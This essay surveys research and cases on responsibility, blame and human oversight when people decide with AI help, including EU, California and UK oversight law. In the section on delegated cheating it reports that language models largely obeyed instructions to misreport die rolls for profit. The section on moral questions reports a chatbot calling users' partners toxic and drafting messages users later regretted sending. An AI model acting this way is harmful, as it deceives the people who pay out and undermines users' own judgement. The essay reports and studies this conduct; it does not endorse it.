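If Albright is right, the recommendations made judges less afraid of sanction but no less responsible, because judges had as much control over each decision as before and knew at least as much about the defendant. This was not necessarily bad. Mistaken detentions usually stay hidden, so judges already had a reason to be too harsh, and the recommendations gave them some protection for being lenient. Judges have little need for such protection when a county recommends detention.

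### Cheating through vague instructions

People also want to avoid thinking badly of themselves, and some AI systems make this easier. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used a standard test of honesty. Participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned one cent for each point they reported, so a person who rolled a 2 and reported a 6 gained four cents. Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported their own rolls. The rest used one of three interfaces to tell a machine how to report for them.

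| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

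Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. A participant who cheats by writing rules has to write an instruction such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", which is hard to see as anything but a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to state the lie. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as those in the first study.

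This explanation doesn't account for the drop in honesty from 95% to 75% with the rules, which left no room for denial. The researchers had not expected that drop. The percentages are also hard to compare across interfaces. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have counted as dishonest six times out of seven. However, the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls, and when they changed the dial's labels.

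A third study suggests that vagueness alone isn't enough to make people request more cheating. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, which let them be as vague as they liked, but by their own account only about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating. That is close to the rate with explicit rules. They also didn't ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people to. Perhaps it is easier to choose a dishonest setting that someone else has provided than to write your own hint.

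When instructed to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. The language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly obeyed. Task-specific warnings reduced the models' obedience but usually did not eliminate it.

All of this concerns people giving instructions to a machine, so it applies only by analogy to people reading a machine's output, but the analogy is worth taking seriously. A landlord who wants to turn down an applicant can easily tell himself that "elevated concern" means "reject". He would find this harder if the report gave a "12% chance of missing a payment". Researchers could test this by showing people the same prediction in vague and precise terms, paying them more for one reading than the other, and checking whether the vague wording made the profitable reading more common.

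### Moral questions for chatbots

Some people ask a chatbot to judge right and wrong for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise groups of them. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

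A conversation counted as severe if the user systematically handed over moral judgement, for example by saying that they trusted only the chatbot's ethical guidance. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations met this standard. In one group of severe cases, users asked whether they were in the wrong in a romantic relationship, and the chatbot called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Across moderate and severe cases, users rarely objected to the chatbot's verdicts.

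Asking such a question doesn't mean a person is avoiding responsibility. People ask friends and priests the same thing, often because they take the decision seriously. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as a problem in itself. Their ratings measure the potential for a chatbot's values to replace the user's. They found no clear case of this happening, but they could have detected one only if the user had said so in the same conversation.

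The researchers did find regret about actions. In about 18 of every 100,000 conversations, users seemed to have acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice. Many had sent a partner or relative a message that the chatbot drafted. Their summaries paraphrase some of these users as saying "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things", and others as blaming themselves for not listening to their own intuition. "It wasn't me" could be a denial of responsibility or a complaint that the message sounded like somebody else. Either way, an adult who reads a message, understands it and sends it has the control and knowledge that responsibility requires.

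Users can also be slow to notice that a chatbot has too much influence over them. They rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm more favorably than the average conversation, so a company that relied on those ratings would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot was doing well.

People who are swayed more by AI advice don't always feel less responsible for their decisions. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia a series of moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. The others first heard answers that went against common moral opinion, from a group of actors on a video call, from a supposed AI, or from a supposed AI that also gave reasons. The supposed AI was a set of recordings. The AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as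 the actors did, and considerably more than the AI that gave none.

Some of the people the AI swayed still felt that the choice was theirs. In an interview afterwards, one said that the AI had offered "something of a hint", but that "the authorship was mine". The researchers offer the interviews only as illustrations. Still, a questionnaire about responsibility would miss this state of mind, because this participant would presumably have reported feeling fully responsible.

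The same experiment separates influence from fear of other people's disapproval. Participants answered aloud and also wrote their answers privately. Among those who heard the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with less than 3% among those who heard an AI. People apparently said what the group wanted to hear and kept their own opinion. They had little reason to pretend with the AI, as one participant suggested by asking "what is AI going to do to me?"

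### Whether accountability makes people check

If people check less when they can leave the work to a machine, they might check more when they have to answer to another person. An experiment that Skitka reports in *Automation* gives an idea of how much checking people skip. In it, 80 students did a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges did not.

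The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of them (omission errors), compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them (commission errors) even though the correct information was on the screen. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six. Yet students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84. Relying on the aid was sensible for most events, which is partly why the habit is hard to break.

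One possible cause is diffusion of responsibility. People who share a task feel less responsible for it because they unconsciously leave part of it to their co-workers. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, extends this explanation to people who share a task with an automated system. If so, holding users personally accountable should counteract the effect.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students, who had to identify enemies in a simulated battle using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this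 difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights, and imposing accountability on them made no significant difference to their performance. However, pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments. The researchers found this link only when they looked back through their data, and it may not be causal. Conscientiousness could lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

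An experimenter's demand for accountability probably adds little for pilots because they already expect to answer for their flying. Students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody, so the same demand is a large change for them. It is less likely that the pilots had no room to improve, since a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that experts as well as beginners become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't prevent this.

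The experiments also had correct answers that participants could find by looking at another instrument. Someone who expects questions about her accuracy in such a task can best prepare by checking that instrument. A bail judge who expects questions can instead follow the recommendation and say so later. Accountability might therefore make a student check the aid but make a judge follow it. The difference depends on what the forum asks. If it asks only why a released defendant committed a crime, "the tool recommended release" is a fairly safe answer. The judge has a reason to look beyond the score if the forum asks what else she considered, both for people she jailed and for people she released.

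## Whom others blame when an AI-informed decision goes wrong

Employers, juries and newspapers may put most of the blame for a decision on a user who feels little responsibility for it. They usually hear about the decision only after the harm, so they know the outcome, which the user could not have known when deciding. They can err by blaming the user for something she could hardly have prevented, or by blaming the machine without questioning the people who built it, bought it or relied on it.

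### The moral crumple zone

A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, and the technology still appears faultless.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of water. The reactor shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the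 emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

The operators had read their instruments correctly, but the readings were misleading. News coverage in the following weeks still blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. Elish observes that "human error" in such reports generally means the operator's error and not the designer's. Managers at the plant had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running.

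Elish claims that the operators took blame out of proportion to their control, not that they did nothing wrong. A person whom everyone blames is therefore not always a moral crumple zone. Dunn, the radiologist who wrote "confirmed cancer" to get her patient an early operation, would deserve the blame. Costa would be a moral crumple zone if the hospital blamed her for missing the edge of the nodule in the twenty seconds it had allowed her.

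People choose a scapegoat, usually to protect themselves, but a moral crumple zone can form without anyone choosing it, because of how an organisation or regulator has defined the operator's job. Elish gives the example of aircraft autopilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. Research has shown for decades that people handle such sudden handovers badly. But if the pilot fails to recover the aircraft, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can be said to have failed.

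When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients overdoses, people blamed the computer rather than the technicians. If a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician gave another. The New York Times attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake". Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because they could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and because months of inquiry had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public.

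In the case of the Therac-25, blaming the computer was fairer than blaming the technicians, but it can also end an inquiry too soon. A computer cannot explain itself to a patient's family or pay them damages. The software was faulty because of what particular people had written, tested and approved, and Helen Nissenbaum used the case as an example of the problem of many hands.

Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage. It shows that moral crumple zones occur, but it can't show whether people generally blame a human more when the other party is a machine.

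### Dividing blame between a person and an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 1,801 people. Participants read about a bank employee who assessed loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. The work was otherwise the same. An audit then found the pair responsible for a mistake, without identifying which of the two had made it. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the employee and the AI or colleague. In some versions, participants imagined being the employee.

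| Mistake | Who the employee was | Employee's share with an AI partner | Employee's share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory loan limits (study 1) | The participant | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial records (study 2) | Someone else | 65 or 66 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| Loans that clients couldn't repay (study 3) | The participant | 59 | 48 |
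| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | The participant | 56 | 45 |

In every comparison, the employee got a larger share of the responsibility when the partner was an AI, by 7 to about 14 points. (The paper gives two slightly different averages for the falsified records.) The gap was about as large for a clerical mistake as for fraud, and it appeared even when participants had to take the extra responsibility themselves.

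Participants still assigned the AI a good deal of the responsibility, between roughly 35 and 52 points. Their answers about an AI partner were much more spread out than their answers when both partners were human, most of which were fairly close to the average. Some participants may have given the human nearly all the blame while others blamed the AI, so the results don't show that everyone shifts a little blame from the AI to the human.

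The slider also forced participants to divide a fixed amount of responsibility, so every point they took from the AI went to the employee. Participants who thought that a program can't be responsible for anything could express this only by raising the employee's score. They also couldn't directly blame the bank that had bought the system or the company that had built it, although both would be obvious candidates for blame in a real scandal. Participants who wanted to blame the developer could perhaps have given more points to the AI, but nobody can tell from the scores who did this.

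Nyilasy and colleagues think the cause is that people see AI as less autonomous than a human, because it works within limits that others have set. In the second study, participants rated the employee's autonomy relative to the partner's at about 70 out of 100 when the partner was an AI and 53 when it was a colleague. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed about 5 of the 12 extra points of responsibility that the employee received on average to this difference. The results did not support two other explanations. Participants thought that the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility. Working with an AI also did not make people feel that their own worth was under threat.

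The evidence that autonomy causes the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen a rating that justified their earlier answer. A stronger test would vary the AI's autonomy, for example by telling some participants that the bank let it approve loans alone, and measure whether the employee's share of the responsibility fell.

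All four experiments used imagined cases from one industry, and participants had nothing to lose by accepting blame. The researchers also did not preregister the studies (publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data), so they could have settled on analyses that happened to support their hypotheses. The first study alone would not be convincing, since its result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the next three found the same effect with stronger statistical support, and the data are public.

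### Why users may feel less responsible and still get more blame

The apparent conflict between these results and the drone experiment, in which overseers felt less responsible for a crash when an AI had left them with one option, may reflect differences in what the studies compared and measured. The drone overseers all worked with an AI, whereas the loan employees worked with either an AI or a person. The drone study also measured each party's responsibility separately, while the loan studies measured only each party's share.

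Working with an AI can lower a person's rating of her own responsibility for a mistake, yet leave her with a larger share of the total than if she had worked with a colleague. Suppose a loan officer would rate her responsibility at 6 out of 7 if she had made a mistake alone. If she had made it with a colleague, she would give each of them 4, so her share would be half. If she had made it with an AI, she would give herself 4 and the AI 2, so her share would be two-thirds.

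People may also be less willing to take responsibility when they have made a real mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Dong and Bocian found that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. In the loan studies, participants who imagined themselves as the employee took more responsibility when they had an AI partner, but they had not actually treated any applicant unfairly. A loan officer who had done so would have a reason to blame the software.

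In the fourth study, participants gave themselves 56 points of blame when they had an AI partner but gave 64 to a stranger called Jo. They were also easier on themselves when the partner was human, so the AI did not cause the difference. Still, the difference means that a user who thinks she has accepted a fair share of the blame should expect others to assign her more.

### Whether explanations shift blame to users

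Baum and colleagues argued that users often cannot be responsible for a decision without an explanation of the AI's output. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), warned that explanations could also lead observers to blame the wrong people. If a system seems to explain itself, observers may see it as an agent that deserves blame and lose sight of its developers. They may also overestimate how much control the people who receive the explanation have. Lima and colleagues were mainly concerned about patients and others affected by the decisions, but their argument also applies to users.

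Suppose Herbert, the hiring manager, had received a note giving "career history" as the reason the program rejected April. If she then complained, the vendor could say that Herbert saw the reason and accepted it. But he would not have learned from the note that the program was biased against Black women, so it would have made him look better informed without giving him the knowledge he needed. Baum and colleagues have in mind explanations that help the user find a mistake, whereas Lima and colleagues worry about explanations that only appear to help.

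Later experiments have not supported the warning. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 people and found that an AI system's explainability did not affect how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users. These studies tested how the public reacts to a described case, so they don't settle what would happen in a dispute where a vendor's lawyer presents the explanation and argues that the user should have acted on it.

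### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Blame from others can have legal consequences for doctors, because a jury may decide whether they were negligent. Researchers study this by having ordinary people read a short account of a lawsuit and judge it as mock jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios. In each, an AI system recommended standard or non-standard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed.

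When the AI recommended standard treatment, a doctor was safer accepting the advice than rejecting it. But when the AI recommended non-standard treatment, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment got no similar protection. This is surprising, because a doctor accused of negligence would normally hope to defend herself by saying she did what most doctors do. The study was done before chatbots made AI advice familiar to most people, so jurors today might respond differently.

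Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) studied a more common situation in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. About 1,300 people read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. In some versions the radiologist worked without AI, in others the AI also missed the problem, and in others the AI found it but the radiologist disagreed.

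In the brain-bleed case, nearly three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed, compared with a little over half when the radiologist had worked without AI. The cancer case followed the same pattern. When the AI had also missed the problem, participants were not clearly more lenient toward the radiologist than when no AI was used.

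The harsher judgement may be justified. An AI alert gives a radiologist a reason to look again, and someone who dismisses a good warning is more to blame than someone who never had one. The quality of the warning depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. When the researchers told participants the false alarm rate in the brain-bleed case, fewer of them sided with the patient.

The doctor has to decide before anyone knows whether the AI is right. Suppose a hospital's software flags 100 scans for bleeding, and only 10 of the patients really have a bleed. A careful radiologist dismisses 90 of the flags, 88 of them correctly. Each of the 2 patients whose bleeds she missed can show a jury that the software found the bleed and she overruled it. The 88 patients she saved from further tests will probably never know, so they can't speak in her favour.

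She could protect herself by following every flag, but then 90 people without a bleed would have unnecessary tests, which might harm some of them. A patient injured this way could ask why she deferred to software that is usually wrong. She can therefore be blamed for overriding the AI or for following it, depending on how the case turns out. Following it may still feel safer, because a missed bleed with a recorded warning is easier to explain to a jury than an unnecessary test. Kentucky's judges may have had a similar reason to follow recommendations, but it made releasing people easier for them, whereas the radiologist has a reason to test healthy patients.

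Mock jurors get much less information than real ones. They read a page or so, usually alone, and don't hear expert witnesses or argue about the verdict with other jurors. A good defence lawyer would make sure a real jury heard about the 88 correct dismissals. The experiments are better evidence of how jurors might first react to a case than of how often doctors would lose in court.

### The Baltimore County gun alert

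On October 20, 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School and handcuffed him. He had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice. Omnilert, an AI system that searched video from the school's cameras for guns, had raised an alert about him. Three officials had cancelled the alert before anyone sent the police.

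The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) and a state inspector general's findings show how the alert passed from one reader to the next.

| Time | Who read it | What they had in front of them | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's own team | The image that the software had flagged | Sent it to the school district |
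| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department | The alert | Cancelled it |
| By 7:17 p.m. | The principal | A text message with a link to the video | Reported the alert to the school's police officer |
| After 7:17 p.m. | The school's police officer | The principal's report | Called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first patrol officer | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Arrived at the school |

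According to the inspector general's report, as described by The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the link in the message, paused the video and enlarged the image. Someone doing this on a phone could easily miss the second text message, which cancelled the alert. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

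The principal arguably also changed the alert's purpose by treating it as a reason to contact an officer. The district says it sends alerts to principals only "for awareness purposes", and that its safety office decides whether to call the police. But it isn't clear that anyone had properly explained this. Investigators couldn't confirm the district's claim that it had trained principals in person, because the district supplied no attendance records.

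The report that reached the patrol officers left out most of the reasons to doubt the alert. According to BIN News' *Black Student Held At Gunpoint After AI System Mistakes Doritos For Gun* (2025), the police department said its officers were responding to a "suspicious person with a weapon". That wording doesn't mention that a program had guessed there was a weapon from a camera image, or that anyone had reviewed the guess. It hid the doubt much as the word "confirmed" did in Dunn's report, except that nobody at Kenwood seems to have meant to deceive anyone.

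Each organisation described its own part as having gone more or less as it should. Omnilert told reporters that its involvement had "concluded" once its system marked the event as resolved, and that the system "operated as designed", The Independent reported. The school district promised to ensure that staff "fully understand and follow established protocols", which implied that the protocols were sound and that someone had not followed them. The police referred questions about Omnilert to the schools.

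Omnilert's statement is true in a narrow sense, because its system is meant to find possible guns and pass them to people for review, and it did. Under this reasoning, as under the certification rule for autopilots, any failure after the handover is somebody else's. But the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts in the district had required anyone to notify the police. The system therefore relies heavily on people to reject its alerts, and those rejections need to reach everyone who saw the alert.

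The police department's account also leaves out what its own staff knew. Of the 15 people who received the Kenwood alert, 10 worked for the department, and the department's facilitator helped cancel the alert. People in the department therefore knew there was no gun while their colleagues were driving to the school to look for one.

Most of the institutions' explanations pointed to the principal, who only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The principal had some control and could have waited for an answer from the safety office, or at least told the officer that nobody had confirmed the alert. But the principal had not chosen the phone messages, the long list of recipients or the training, and Omnilert's team had also looked at the image and passed it on. The inspector general's recommendations were mostly about procedure. Staff should use the company's app instead of text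 messages, the district should review how many people receive alerts, and district staff and the police should train twice a year.

Headlines mostly blamed the AI. Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* attributed the mistake to the school's "AI security system", and Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that one officer at the scene allegedly muttered "stupid AI cameras". The AI made the first mistake, but people had corrected it within two minutes, and officers arrived with their guns drawn because of what other people did in the next seventeen minutes.

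Allen is Black, and his grandfather asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white. The inspector general found that Omnilert "did not show any bias", reasoning that it analyzes moving objects and doesn't use race. That finding doesn't answer the grandfather's question, which is about how a person responded to the alert. If staff took alerts about Black students more seriously than alerts about white students, that would be selective following. Inspecting the software wouldn't reveal this, so the district would have to compare how staff responded to many alerts about students of each race.

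In November 2026, Allen and three of the friends who were with him sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. Their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law allege in *Omnilert Litigation* that the company's reviewers missed the error and that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols" to protect students from false alerts. No court has tested these claims, and what a vendor legally owes is a separate question from who deserves blame. The students seek damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing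 on cancellations and training staff.

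## What makes human oversight a real decision

Three officials reviewed the gun alert at Kenwood High School and cancelled it within two minutes, as overseers are supposed to do. Human oversight means assigning a person to monitor a system and correct, disregard or stop it. Lawmakers who require it usually hope the overseer will catch the system's errors before they harm anyone. They also want somebody to answer for the decision afterwards.

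Oversight is meant to catch errors and to make someone answerable for the decision, but an overseer can do one without the other. Suppose a bail judge glances at the defendant's name and signs whatever the tool recommends. Her signature is on every order, defendants can seek review of it, and she may have to explain herself, but she catches no errors. Now suppose a bank pays an outside firm to check its loan refusals overnight and reverse the mistaken ones. The firm's staff are good at this, but they leave no notes, and nobody records who handled which file. If they wrongly let a refusal stand, the applicant can't find anyone to explain it.

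Faas and colleagues, who ran the drone experiment, think oversight should be designed according to its purpose. Overseers who are there to prevent ethically bad outcomes need to understand the situation and have real influence over it. If they are there mainly to improve performance, limited understanding and influence may matter less.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what people need to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026. The developer either builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out.

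Oversight must also address "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Developers must therefore consider some reinterpretations of the output. If a developer can foresee that judges will use a pretrial score to set prison sentences, it must plan for that use as well as for bail hearings.

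The article then lists five things the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act doesn't govern American courts, but the bail example shows what each would involve.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What the bail judge would need |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The tool's local error rate, and a way to spot another man's convictions in the file |
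| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | A reminder that people tend to follow recommendations against other evidence |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | An explanation that "high risk" covers rearrest for any offence |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The power to release the man despite "detention recommended" |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it | A way to have the tool suspended if it keeps mixing up files |

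Point (c) is the closest the Act comes to a rule about reinterpretation. It requires the developer to supply the system in a form that enables overseers to interpret its output correctly, but Article 14 doesn't penalise an overseer who still gets it wrong. A judge who thinks a defendant is "dangerous" can fairly complain about the developer if the report gives only "high risk", but has much less to complain about if it gives "35% chance of rearrest for any offence, including theft".

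The power to disregard an output, in point (d), depends on point (c). A judge who believes the tool has found a dangerous man has no reason to disregard its output and release him.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the list requires overseers to understand the system's output but does not cover its input. In the Fargo case, even if the detectives had known exactly how much weight a facial recognition match deserved, they would still have been wrong about which photograph the software had searched for. Sterz and her co-authors also find it odd that the list singles out automation bias when many other biases affect overseers.

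For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate. How much a second person helps depends on what that person checks. If a second examiner in New York had only compared the faces, he might well have agreed that Trevis Williams looked like the man in the video.

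The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Support may turn out to matter most. Costa, the radiologist with twenty seconds for each scan, was competent and had the authority to write what she liked, but a hospital that gave her so little time does not seem to have supported her. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create certain serious risks. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, though these may show what the system produced but not how the overseer understood it.

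These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool indefinitely without meeting the new oversight rules.

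### Tests of human involvement in California and the UK

California and the UK have rules for automated decisions, so they need a way to tell whether a human was involved enough for a decision to fall outside those rules. California's definitions are in section 7001 of the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), from the state's privacy agency, the CPPA. According to the agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, its requirements cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement".

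Faegre Drinker's law firm summary, *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, quotes California's requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that use this technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

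This test can detect when a reviewer lacks understanding or time, but not when she is dishonest. Of the radiologists in the lung example, Brandt would fail because she didn't know what a score of 80 meant, and Costa would probably fail because she had no time to analyse the scan. Dunn would pass, even though she wrote "confirmed cancer" when she knew it wasn't, because she understood the score, had time to study the scan and had the authority to decide.

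Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. The relevant section has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations on whether involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

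The same Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The judge who signs everything would pass this test, because she could have rejected each decision. She would struggle to pass the ordinary test, at least if courts agree with *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions by LOTI, London's public-sector technology office, and the law firm Shoosmiths. It says that a token gesture is not enough and that review should be competent, meaningful and prompt.

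California's test is easier to apply in advance, because a business can check whether its reviewers are trained and able to change decisions. The British test can adapt to cases nobody foresaw, but a deployer can't be sure it has passed until a regulator or court says so.

In both places, involving a human can free a deployer from obligations. In the UK, someone subject to a significant, solely automated decision must be able to learn about it, make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act doesn't require these safeguards if a reviewer was meaningfully involved, though LOTI notes that other laws may still impose similar ones. The person loses little if the reviewer really considered the case, but if the review was a formality and nobody finds out, they get neither the safeguards nor a considered decision. Article 14 gives deployers less reason to add a nominal reviewer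 because it requires oversight of high-risk systems rather than offering an exemption for it.

The National Law Review predicts that fairly senior staff will do the reviewing in California, since they have the authority to change decisions. That might protect junior employees from blame for decisions they could not change. But a senior manager may know less about an applicant than the clerk who spoke to her.

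### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and they define an effective overseer as someone who meets four conditions. The judge in the bail example meets only some of them.

The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She has it because she can release the man regardless of the report's recommendation.

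She also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. She lacks this because the report shows a label instead of the 35%, omits that the figure covers shoplifting, and can't be used to work out how a curfew would change it. She could perhaps have looked some of this up, which affects how much she is to blame, but the oversight fails whether or not her ignorance was excusable.

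Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of her options and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention. The paper's example is a person who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. A judge presumably has self-control at her first hearing of the day but may not after forty hearings of three minutes each.

The last condition is fitting intentions, which means an overseer must want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. For a bail judge, the risks include needless detention. If she jails the man because a wrongful release could make the newspapers and a wrongful detention will not, she is protecting herself rather than overseeing the tool.

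The first three conditions are also what Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility, so they summarise their view as

Effectiveness = Moral responsibility + Fitting intentions

On this view, an overseer can be fully responsible for a decision and still be useless as a safeguard. Dunn, for example, was responsible for her report because she had the power, knowledge and self-control to report the scan correctly, but she used them to mislead the surgeon.

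Fitting intentions are hard to secure by law. Sterz and colleagues find little in the AI Act that corresponds to them, because the Act regulates what people do and not why they do it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions or conflicting interests, but could encourage better intentions by making the work more motivating and satisfying. Holding overseers accountable may also help, but requiring a report for every override can backfire, because an overseer who thinks her explanation will sound weak may decide not to override.

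Some people also have another duty that conflicts with oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must prevent a hiring tool from treating applicants unfairly but must also invite only the best candidates. She can't do both if the only way to correct an unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. Most of the people in the earlier examples have two such roles, because they use the system to do their work and are also supposed to check it.

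The word "sufficient" is a weakness in the conditions. Sterz and her co-authors leave it vague on purpose, since a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. But they also say that an overseer knows enough if what she knows lets her achieve her objectives. So whenever a well-meaning and attentive overseer with the power to act misses an error, one can easily conclude that she lacked sufficient knowledge. This makes the conditions good for diagnosing a failure but less useful to a county that wants to know in advance whether its judges will catch errors. The county would have to test the judges, for example with practice cases that contain known mistakes.

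### Options that change nothing

Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has only pseudo-choices lacks causal power. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace where nobody takes the overseer's actions into account.

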